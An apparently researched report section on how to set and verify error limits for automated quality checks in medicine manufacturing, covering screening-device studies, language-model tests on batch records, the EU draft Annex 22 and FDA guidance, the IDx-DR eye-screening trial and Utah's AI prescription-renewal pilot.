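The 0.1 is an average, equivalent to one defective batch in every ten runs of 10,000. The useless system has the highest accuracy. The other three have almost the same accuracy, although one releases 150 times as many defective batches as another.

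An accuracy target for the accepted outputs doesn't solve the problem either. If the manufacturer reviews the failures and accepts the passes, 99.8% of the accepted decisions are right for the system that catches 85% of defects. But defects are so rare that passing everything would already be right 99% of the time. LIBRO's precision of about 0.85 was likewise the share of the suggestions it showed that were correct, not the share of bugs it caught.

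A manufacturer therefore needs one limit on false acceptance and another on false rejection. Let $N$ be the number of batches, $\pi$ the share that are defective (the base rate), $s$ the share of defects that the system catches, and $c$ the share of the remaining defects that later checks catch. The average number of defective batches that reach patients is

$$D = N\pi(1-s)(1-c)$$

The limit on defective batches depends on the harm a defect could do, so bacteria in an injection need a stricter limit than a missing signature on a form. Suppose the manufacturer allows an average of one defective batch in 10,000. If 1% of batches are defective and there is no later check, the system has to catch 99% of defects. If 10% are defective, it has to catch 99.9%. If 1% are defective but a later check catches 90% of what the system misses, the system only has to catch 90%.

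The later check has to be able to find what the first one missed. A second reader who sees only the model's summary of a batch record will probably repeat any error in it. Rechecking a small random sample also leaves most missed defects undetected. *Multiphase evaluation of portable medicines quality screening devices* reports that inspectors in Laos who screen medicines from pharmacies send every failure and 10% of the passes to the national laboratory. With the system that releases 15 defective batches, rechecking 10% of the passes would catch one or two of them. The rechecks are more useful for measuring how often screening misses a defect.

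The limit on false rejection depends on what happens to a batch that fails. The manufacturer can tolerate more false rejections if a failure only starts an investigation than if the batch is destroyed, although delays can cause shortages. Frequent false rejections may also make investigators more likely to dismiss a real defect. At a 99% catch rate, the system stops 594 batches and only 99 of them are defective, so investigators would find nothing wrong with five out of six and might start to expect a false alarm.

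A high catch rate is hard to prove with ordinary batches. By the rule of three, showing that a system misses fewer than 0.1% of defects takes about 3,000 defective batches without a miss. If 1% of batches are defective, the manufacturer would have to process about 300,000 to find that many, so it would need to deliberately make defective samples or plant errors in records.

### How often people and devices miss bad medicines

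Few published studies show how often analysts in release laboratories, or the people who review batch records, make mistakes. Better figures exist for people who screen medicines already on sale. They look for falsified medicines, which are fakes and often contain no active ingredient, and substandard ones, which come from authorised manufacturers but fail their specifications. Studies of this screening report its sensitivity, the share of poor-quality medicines that fail it, and its specificity, the share of good ones that pass.

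The Minilab is a widely used kit for thin-layer chromatography. The user puts a spot of dissolved medicine on a plate, lets a solvent carry it along, and compares by eye its distance travelled, size and darkness with those of a reference. In *Screening for substandard and falsified medicines in Nigeria using visual inspection*, users tested 228 samples and identified all four that lacked the declared ingredient. On the first reading, they also wrongly reported the ingredient missing from two of the other 224, a false rejection rate of 0.9%, but repeat tests corrected both errors.

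The users did much worse at judging strength. Twenty samples, including the four fakes, contained less than 80% of the stated amount, and the users caught seven of them (35%). Those seven included all four fakes, so the users caught only three of the sixteen samples that had some of the right ingredient but too little of it.

Zambrzycki, Caillet and colleagues (2021), in *Laboratory evaluation of twelve portable devices for medicine quality screening*, found the same divide across many technologies. They made weak tablets in the laboratory with 50% or 80% of the intended ingredient, and tested them alongside good medicines and fakes. These are the results for six of the devices:

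| Device | Sensitivity: no ingredient or the wrong one | Sensitivity: 50% or 80% strength | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDa (mass spectrometer) | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Minilab | 100% | 59.5% | 100% |
| MicroPHAZIR RX (near-infrared) | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| TruScan RM (laser) | 100% | 22.2% | 100% |
| Neospectra 2.5 (near-infrared) | 100% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Paper test cards | 100% | 0% | 100% |

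A claim that one of these devices is "100% sensitive" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the type of defect. The spectrometers compare the light from a sample with a stored pattern for the genuine product, and a tablet at 80% strength can still match that pattern well. The QDa measures the amount of active ingredient, so it caught every weak tablet, but it also wrongly rejected two of the 24 good samples. At that rate, it would reject about 825 of the 9,900 good batches in the example above.

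The perfect specificities are also less certain than they look. MicroPHAZIR passed all 22 good samples, but the lower end of the researchers' confidence interval for its specificity is 84.6%. Most operators knew what they were testing, which may have improved the results for devices read by eye. However, the spectrometers used the manufacturers' default settings, and better thresholds might have caught more weak tablets.

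Zambrzycki and colleagues retested only the samples that failed, and took the most common result of three. This makes the specificity look better and the sensitivity slightly worse. If a device wrongly fails a good sample 10% of the time in a single test, and its errors are independent, the good sample fails overall only 1.9% of the time. A bad sample that the device catches 80% of the time in a single test fails overall 77% of the time. This is often worthwhile, but retesting only the failures can't catch a bad medicine that passed the first test.

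Identity tests read by eye can also fail to distinguish similar drugs. In *Usefulness of medicine screening tools in the frame of pharmaceutical post-marketing surveillance*, paper cards gave the expected colours for all 150 samples of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, including six that failed the HPLC test of content. But three related antibiotics gave the same colours and a fourth came close, so the cards can't reliably detect when one of these has been substituted for ciprofloxacin. Under Q2(R2), an identity test should detect this kind of substitution.

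Results also depend on who reads the test and which medicines it is used on. The review *Field detection devices for screening the quality of medicines* found that Minilab results varied with the user. It describes a Chinese study in which the kit detected none of 77 substandard samples, though most contained more than 80% of the stated amount of the ingredient, and the Minilab isn't claimed to detect such small shortfalls. Combining tests doesn't always improve detection. In *Usefulness of combined screening methods for rapid detection of falsified and/or substandard medicines*, sensitivity was 0.50 for the Minilab and 0.83 for a simple colour test. Combining them also gave 0.83, but the study had too few bad samples to be conclusive.

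Machine learning has not removed these problems. In Maffioli and Anyakora (2025), *A comparative study between Near-Infrared (NIR) spectrometer and High-Performance Liquid Chromatography (HPLC)*, a commercial handheld device used a machine-learning algorithm to judge medicines from Nigerian pharmacies. The researchers checked 246 samples by HPLC:

| Device's verdict | Poor quality by HPLC | Good quality by HPLC |
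|---|---|---|
| Fail | 7 | 48 |
| Pass | 55 | 136 |

The device's sensitivity was 11% and its specificity 74%. It was right on 58% of the samples, while passing every sample would have been right on 75%. It failed a larger share of the good medicines than of the poor ones, so a medicine that failed was less likely to be poor (13%) than one picked at random (25%).

The device failed only painkillers. It passed every sample of antibiotics, malaria drugs and blood-pressure drugs, so for those its specificity was perfect and its sensitivity was zero. Maffioli and Anyakora suspect that the manufacturer had trained it better on painkillers. The manufacturer, which they don't name, built the library of genuine products and did not disclose its results or all its thresholds.

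The way the researchers chose samples for HPLC may also have distorted the figures. They tested 1,142 medicines with the device and sent 246 for HPLC, including all 55 that failed. Suppose the medicines not sent for HPLC were of poor quality as often as those that passed the device's test and were sent. Then the sensitivity over the whole collection would be about 2% and the specificity about 94%. This correction is rough because the medicines not sent included vitamins, but it suggests that the device rarely failed any medicine and missed nearly all the bad ones.

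Other devices did help inspectors. In *A comparative field evaluation of six medicine quality screening devices in Laos*, 16 government inspectors checked the stock of a model pharmacy, first by eye and then with devices. They misclassified significantly fewer samples with three of the six devices than by eye. But inspectors with a device generally spent less time looking at the medicines. A spectrometer can't detect a misspelled label, so an inspector who trusts it too much might miss an obvious fake.

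### Language models and manufacturing records

Direct tests of language models on quality-control work are even harder to find than error rates for people. No published study seems to have measured how often a model misses a defect in a completed batch record or wrongly stops a good batch. Two studies have tested models on related tasks.

Batch manufacturing records document how a manufacturer made each batch and often run to more than a hundred pages of tables, calculations and handwriting. *From Paper to Structured JSON* (Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova, 2026) describes a system that converts these records into structured data. The researchers work for MasterControl, which sells software to drug manufacturers. Their system splits a record into pieces, uses language models to extract the contents of each piece, joins the results and checks them against a fixed format.

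The system was tested on three records of 15 to 66 pages. In the example reported in detail, it preserved the order of the steps, the calculations and the units perfectly, but its accuracy on individual fields was 79%. At that rate, a record with 500 fields would contain about 105 errors. The system also gave this record a "composite confidence score" of 89%, which combines several measures of quality and is not the probability that a field is right. Because the score covers the whole record, it also can't show a reviewer which fields are wrong, though the system does flag some uncertain content separately.

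Agarwal and colleagues leave quality decisions to people. Conversion errors could still affect those decisions if a reviewer relied on the structured version. A model could also remove the evidence of a defect by replacing an impossible reading in the original with a plausible one.

The other study is about finding information once it is in a database. *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Bhetwal, Bastakoti and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on turning 60 questions into database queries. The database had about 63,000 rows of invented data on batches, equipment and cleaning. The researchers chose models that run on a laptop because manufacturers are often reluctant to send batch data to an outside company.

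Their main measure of quality compares the rows that the model's query returns, $A$, with those that a correct query returns, $B$:

$$\text{factual consistency} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score is the number of rows in both sets divided by the number in either. If six rows are correct and the model returns three of them plus three wrong ones, the score is 3/9, or 0.33. The best model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, averaged 0.34. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.30, although 93% of its queries passed the automatic validity checks. Meditron 7B, a model with extra medical training, produced no valid queries.

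These scores are probably a poor guide to how the largest current models would perform. One person also designed the database and wrote all the reference queries, so the measure may reflect that person's choices. But the gap between valid queries and correct results would matter with any model. A query for failed cleaning cycles that leaves out one machine will run normally and return an incomplete list. Bhetwal and colleagues write that this kind of error is arguably worse than a query that doesn't run, because the result can pass an initial review. They conclude that regulated use still needs human review and another layer of checks. European draft rules on AI in medicine manufacturing also address how to divide work between people and AI.

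## European rules on AI in medicine manufacturing

Companies that make medicines for the European Union must follow its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates, proposed adding rules on AI. PIC/S's six-page draft, *Annex 22*, would keep language models out of the most important manufacturing decisions. It is not yet in force, and EMA is reconsidering the exclusion.

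### What the draft covers

The draft applies to "critical" uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models for these uses must be static (they don't keep learning during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always produce identical outputs). A camera system that sorts vials into "accept" and "reject" could meet both conditions. It may calculate a probability for each vial, as long as the same image always gets the same verdict.

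The draft concludes from these conditions that generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies could still use them for other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable. Searching a batch record for defects would probably count as critical, because a missed defect could reach patients.

The exclusion doesn't quite follow from the two conditions. A company can run an open model on its own computers, freeze it and have it always pick the most probable token. If the company also controls the small rounding differences described earlier, the same input will always give the same output. The model would then meet both conditions, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

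### Intended use and test data

Before testing begins, an expert in the manufacturing process must approve a description of the model's task and its inputs, including rare ones. Where appropriate, the company divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by site, equipment or type of defect, and can set different acceptance criteria for each. This guards against the problem in the drug-label study, where results were good on average even though a quarter of the entries in one section were wrong.

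The test data must cover every subgroup, with enough cases in each for "adequate statistical confidence". The draft gives no number, but the number needed could be large. Suppose a company has three sites and five types of defect, and wants to show with 95% confidence for each of the 15 subgroups that a model misses fewer than 1% of defects. The model would have to catch all of 299 defective examples in each subgroup, or about 4,500 in total.

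The labels on the test cases need "a very high degree of correctness", which might require several independent experts or laboratory tests. The draft advises against using generative AI to create test data or labels, so a company that used a language model to generate fictional defective batch records would have to justify doing so.

Test cases must also be new to the model. If the company sets them aside from a larger collection, the developers must never have had access to them. The company also has to record how many times it has used each test set, but the draft doesn't limit the number of uses or require a statistical correction for repeated use.

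### How good the model has to be

The company chooses its own measures of performance and sets the passing values before the test. For a model that accepts or rejects products, the draft suggests sensitivity, specificity, accuracy, precision and the F1 score, among others. F1 combines precision $P$, here the share of rejected products that are really defective, with sensitivity $S$, the share of defective products that the model rejects:

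$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

Whether a model passes can depend on the measure chosen. In the earlier example of 10,000 batches, the system that catches 99% of defects has an F1 score of 0.285, and the one that catches 99.9% has a score of 0.288, although the first releases ten times as many defective batches.

The draft sets no minimum accuracy, but its "No decrease" clause requires acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The company therefore has to know how well that process works. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate.

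Measuring sensitivity precisely takes many cases. If a company plants 200 defects and its reviewers catch 180, their measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%. A model that catches 182 of the same 200 looks slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The draft doesn't specify how to allow for this uncertainty.

The clause is also unclear about models that are better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of defective batches and wrongly stop 2% of good ones, while a model catches 99% and wrongly stops 5%. Among 10,000 batches with 100 defective ones, the model would release one defective batch instead of five, but would stop 495 good ones instead of 198. If the company has set criteria for both sensitivity and specificity, the clause, read literally, would rule out this model even though it protects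 patients better.

The clause can also be too lenient. If reviewers miss 20% of defects, a model that also misses 20% would pass. The company would still need to work out how many defective batches could reach patients and whether that number is acceptable.

### Confidence scores and undecided cases

The draft has two short paragraphs on confidence. During testing, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction or classification "where applicable". The model should have an appropriate confidence threshold, and if a score is "very low", the company should consider having the model mark the case as "undecided" instead of giving an answer.

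The log would be useful because a company with both the scores and the correct answers can measure calibration and discrimination. But the draft requires neither measurement and gives no value for the threshold. A rule for very low scores is also too weak for high-stakes work. In the earlier example where an error costs 100 times as much as a review, a reviewer should check a verdict with a 95% chance of being right, but few people would call 0.95 very low.

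Undecided cases also make performance harder to measure. Suppose a model rejects 85 of 100 defective batches, passes five and marks ten as undecided. Its sensitivity is 94% if the company leaves out the undecided batches, 95% if it counts them as caught and 85% if it counts them as missed. If reviewers then catch eight of the ten, the model and reviewers together catch 93%. This last figure is the fairest to compare with the old process, but the draft doesn't specify which figure to use.

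### Less testing in exchange for human review

When a person makes the final decision with a model's help, the draft allows less testing of the model. The company must then define that person's responsibilities, monitor their performance "like any other manual process" and keep records of the review. Depending on the risk, someone may have to check every output.

Even that may not be enough. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations (departures from normal procedure). The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. There it rated every deviation as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high, because words from its training data, such as "sterile", were missing.

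The quality team had approved every rating because each looked reasonable on its own. The company found the error only when it compared several months of ratings across sites. It now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

### The case for excluding language models

Testing a system is useful only if the system later works as it did during the test. If a language model's outputs vary, a company investigating a defective batch may be unable to reproduce the decision that released it. An employee could also rerun the model until it approved a doubtful record, as some laboratories retest a sample until they get the result they want.

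The range of possible inputs is a more serious problem. An inspection camera photographs similar vials under the same lamp, so a company can describe and test most of the variation in its images. A model that processes investigation reports may receive anything an employee can write, and even thousands of test reports would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible wordings.

Language models also make plausible mistakes that a reviewer may have no reason to question, such as inventing an explanation for a failed laboratory result.

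Drapeau points out two more problems with models from outside suppliers. The company usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that its test cases were new to the model. The supplier may also change the model in ways the company can't detect, and the old test results may then no longer apply.

He also argues that token probability doesn't measure factual correctness, so a model can't be relied on to recognise when it should be undecided. That is a fair criticism of raw token probabilities, but some of the scores in earlier sections separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. When the accuracy target was strict, however, they often accepted few or no answers.

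### The case for judging each use by its risk

Critics of the exclusion want the rules to depend on what a model does and how much harm it could cause, rather than on the technology. The draft already does this to some extent by distinguishing critical uses from others. The disagreement is about whether the rules should treat all critical uses the same way.

For example, a model that points out possible errors to a reviewer who still reads the whole batch record can only help, as long as the reviewer reads as carefully as before. A model that replaces the reviewer could let through defects that a person would have caught. The draft excludes both if they are language models.

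The critics can also point out that varying results are normal in medicine manufacturing. Drapeau gives the example of tests that use living cells, which naturally vary. Companies control these tests by setting limits on their performance. People may also reach different conclusions from the same information on different days, which companies manage with training, procedures and monitoring. Drapeau proposes assessing a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task.

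The comparison with people is limited because two reviewers often make different mistakes, so the second can catch some of the first one's errors. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes at every site. This is a good reason for caution, but making the outputs repeatable wouldn't help, because they would then match even more closely across copies.

### Does repeatability make a model more accurate?

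Suppose that every case has one right answer, and that a company runs a model twice on each case. Let $d$ be the share of cases on which the two answers differ. Whenever they differ, at least one of them is wrong, so the average error rate $e$ must satisfy

$$e \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

A repeatability test can show that a model is inaccurate, but not that it is accurate. If the runs disagree on 10% of cases, at least 5% of the outputs are wrong. If they never disagree, the error rate could still be anywhere from zero to 100%. For example, a system that passes every batch is perfectly repeatable but catches no defects.

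Ding's audit of OpenAI's models, described earlier, is a real example. GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more consistently than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate.

Forcing a model to be repeatable may also do little for its accuracy. Suppose a model has to pass or fail 100 records. It gives the right verdict 90% of the time on 80 of them and 30% of the time on the other 20, so it gets 78 right on average. If the company fixes the model so that it always gives its more common verdict on each record, it will get the first 80 right and the other 20 wrong. Accuracy barely changes, but the model now gets the same 20 records wrong every time, so running it again won't reveal the errors.

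A company doesn't need repeatable outputs to measure a model's accuracy. The rule of three holds even if some answers would change on a second run, as long as the company uses the model in practice the same way it did in the test, with one run per case.

The main benefit of repeatability is that investigators can recreate a decision. A company could get part of that benefit by storing every input and output along with the model version. Repeatability is also a narrow guarantee, because it applies only to identical inputs and no two batch records are alike. A more informative test would be whether a model's verdict stays the same after harmless changes to a record's wording or layout.

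Variation is therefore the weakest of the three reasons for the exclusion. The other two, the wide range of inputs and the plausible errors, apply just as much to a frozen, repeatable language model. They could justify an exclusion for now, because there is no published evidence that any language model finds defects in batch records as reliably as people do. If a model met the draft's requirements for test data and performance in every subgroup, there would be much less reason to exclude it.

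### From the consultation to December 2026

The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). It drew about 1,300 comments on Annex 22. Industry associations asked for a more flexible approach, potentially including language models in critical uses under a "robust risk-based framework", according to meeting notes published in February (EMA, 2026). The regulators took no position at the meeting. EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of the year.

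*European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported from an industry conference that the drafting group had finished reviewing the comments by April. Many commenters opposed a categorical ban on specific technologies. In a May interview with Cell & Gene (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, chair of EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafters had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from a model's determinism to its effect on products and patients, and how to reduce the risks.

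EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six discussion topics to speakers from industry associations, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

EMA's questions, listed in its *Good manufacturing practice*, were more sceptical than the choice of speakers might suggest. EMA asked how reliably guardrails (controls around a model) can catch fabricated data, and what evidence would prove they work. It also asked whether some critical decisions are so sensitive that no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

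EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but none appears to have been published by December 2026. According to Drapeau, the inspectors' group had planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft, and PIC/S did not mention its adoption in news published up to 12 November. No revised or final text appears to have been published since then. The exclusion of language models is therefore still a proposal, which EMA has neither adopted nor withdrawn.

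### The FDA's risk-based draft

The American regulator has taken a different approach. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance on AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including decisions that companies make under US manufacturing rules. It doesn't cover drug discovery, or office work that has no effect on patients, drug quality or study results. It sets out seven steps:

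1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which includes the model's role and any other evidence that will inform the decision.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to show that its outputs are credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

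Risk in the third step depends on the model's influence, which is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision.

In the first of FDA's two hypothetical examples, a model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of an error are both high.

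In the second example, a camera system checks the amount of liquid in every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could cause medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch before release, so FDA rates the camera system's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

This may be too generous if the sample is unlikely to catch what the camera misses. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 vials are underfilled and the camera removes 90 of them. A sample of 20 of the remaining vials has only a 2% chance of including one of the ten it missed. The sample would be much more likely to catch a fault that affected the whole batch, such as a badly adjusted pump. The influence rating should therefore depend on which errors the other evidence can detect.

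If the seventh step shows that a model isn't good enough, the company can add other evidence, do more testing, put more controls in place or change the model. It can also give up that use. Unlike the European draft, the guidance doesn't exclude any type of AI:

| | Draft Annex 22 | FDA draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Not for critical uses | No specific exclusion |
| Strictness of the criteria | At least as high as the performance of the process replaced | Higher for riskier uses |
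| Minimum accuracy | No figure | No figure |
| Confidence | Log scores, set a threshold and consider an "undecided" result | Explain how the company estimated the uncertainty of predictions |
| Repeatable outputs | Required for critical uses | Repeatability studies may help to measure uncertainty |

The FDA does ask for confidence intervals on all performance estimates. If a person works with the model, the FDA also asks the company to evaluate the two together, which would deal with the undecided cases that the European draft leaves open.

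The guidance is not binding, and FDA has marked it "Not for Implementation". FDA also labels it a draft on its website, and no final version seems to have been published by December 2026. In January 2026, EMA and FDA published joint principles on AI in drug development, which include a risk-based approach. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) describes them as voluntary.

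Even without an explicit exclusion, American companies can't skip human review. In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the letter requires an authorised person in the quality unit to review and clear any output from an AI agent. Taken literally, this would rule out an acceptance threshold for such work, because even an output with a confidence score of 0.999 would need a person's approval.

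It isn't clear how far that requirement extends. The letter concerned AI-written documents, and FDA's example of a camera that checks every vial would make little sense if a person had to inspect each one again. National Law Review notes that the letter also leaves open how thorough a review must be, and whether a company could review less as its system proved more reliable.

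## Eye screening and prescription renewal without a doctor's decision

American authorities have already let software make some medical decisions without a clinician approving each one. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Its developer had to reach accuracy targets set before a trial. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic will renew some prescriptions by itself once doctors have checked an initial group. Utah let the system start with real patients and set how many of its decisions doctors would review.

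### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment of this condition, diabetic retinopathy, can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR, an image classifier rather than a language model, lets the staff of an ordinary doctor's office do the screening. Separate detectors identify signs such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their outputs into a result. Patients with more than mild retinopathy should see an eye specialist, and the others should repeat the test later.

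Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. The maker of IDx-DR funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial ended.

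The reference standard didn't rely on the same photographs or on one doctor's opinion. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each eye, along with scans that show swelling in the retina. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures by majority vote, without seeing the software's verdict. Both the software and the readers reached a result for 819 patients:

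| Software's verdict | More than mild disease | Mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |

The sensitivity was therefore 87.4% and the specificity 89.5%. The headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. The model corrects the specificity because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to be sure of finding enough disease.

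The software caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so 24 of the 25 patients it missed had a less advanced form. When patients whose swelling showed only on the scans are included, it caught 47 of 51.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory image set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the tougher reference standard, the novice photographers and the less selected patients. A company relying on the laboratory figure would have expected about 6 missed cases among the 198 instead of 25.

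### How demanding the bars were

The thresholds were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, the performance the researchers planned for when they calculated how many patients to enrol. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The best estimate of sensitivity was above 85%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so a true value of 82% remained plausible. The interval for specificity started at 88.3%, well above the 82.5% threshold.

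The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, justifies the bars only by reference to the expected enrolment and "prespecified regulatory requirements". Neither the summary nor the paper derives them from the harm of a missed case, which is how a cost-based threshold is set.

The FDA did consider harm when it weighed the device's benefits against its risks. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway. A missed case delays treatment, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later tests may still find it.

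Those later tests are not fully independent of the first, because IDx-DR usually gives the same patient the same result. In a separate study, operators tested 24 patients ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time. If each test missed 13% of cases at random, two tests would miss fewer than 2%, but with results this consistent, a second test would help mainly because the disease had become worse and easier to see.

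### Photographs the software can't read

IDx-DR checks the quality of each photograph before checking it for disease, and alerts the operator within seconds if the focus, lighting or framing is poor. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and can try three more times. If the photographs are still too poor, the software gives no result, and the instructions call for the doctor to retest the patient immediately or refer them to a specialist.

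This is an acceptance rule based on the quality of the input instead of confidence in the answer. Its coverage was 96.1%. Of the 852 patients with a reference grading, 33 got no verdict, and 10 of those had more than mild disease. (FDA's summary gives 38 patients without a verdict, and also 10 with disease.)

As with the "undecided" results in the European draft, sensitivity depends on how one counts these patients. It is 87.4% if they are left out, 83.2% if they count as missed and 88.0% if they count as caught. The last figure is fair only if the doctor refers them.

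Another 40 patients had no reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the 85% threshold but above the 75% that the test had to rule out.

### Use since 2018

The product is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

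*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a later randomised trial, ACCESS, which concerned access instead of accuracy. Autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. The paper also describes a test of a rival system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme, in which its sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 95.7%. The EyeArt test is much stronger evidence about performance in routine screening than a trial with 198 diseased patients, but it applies to a different product, and sensitivity alone doesn't show how many healthy people the system would refer.

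The accuracy requirements have also changed. For AEYE-DS, a similar device that FDA cleared in 2022, the acceptance criteria were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. It scored 93% and 91%. Neither pair of criteria looks like a fixed minimum for safe screening, since one device had a stricter requirement for missed disease and the other for false alarms.

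### What Utah allowed

Doctronic's system is conversational and uses generative AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the pilot. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. For twelve months, the system may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose.

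The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and asthma inhalers. It excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injections. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excludes higher-risk medicines and those that need regular laboratory tests. But the list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

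A renewal has four steps:

1. The system verifies the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. It checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

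The system must refer a case to a doctor if the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the patient falls outside the guidelines, or there are signs of a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The agreement also refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but gives no values.

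Doctors must review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (News reports differ on these rules. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.) The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no minimum rate for ending a phase.

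### The 99.2% and the results so far

In its application, Doctronic wrote that its system's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of cases. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, whose authors include the company's two founders. The system and the doctor gave the same main diagnosis in only 81% of those visits. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and preferred the system's in 36.1% of them. The study did not test renewals. An urgent-care doctor decides how to treat a new complaint, whereas the danger in a renewal is often a change since the original prescription, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys.

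The state published results from the first five months of the pilot in May, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports them as percentages. They work out as follows:

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| System recommended renewal, and only a second doctor agreed | 43 |
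| System recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| System passed the case on, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| System passed the case on, and the doctor found this too cautious | 87 |

Coverage would therefore have been 72%. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The doctors who disagreed wanted more information, so the renewals they questioned weren't necessarily harmful. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. The sample was also small, because the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began.

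The 97% is too generous because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. If the second doctor had reviewed all 720 recommended renewals and questioned 65, as the first doctor did, including the 22 that both doubted, at least one doctor would have questioned 108. Both doctors would have been satisfied with the remaining 85%.

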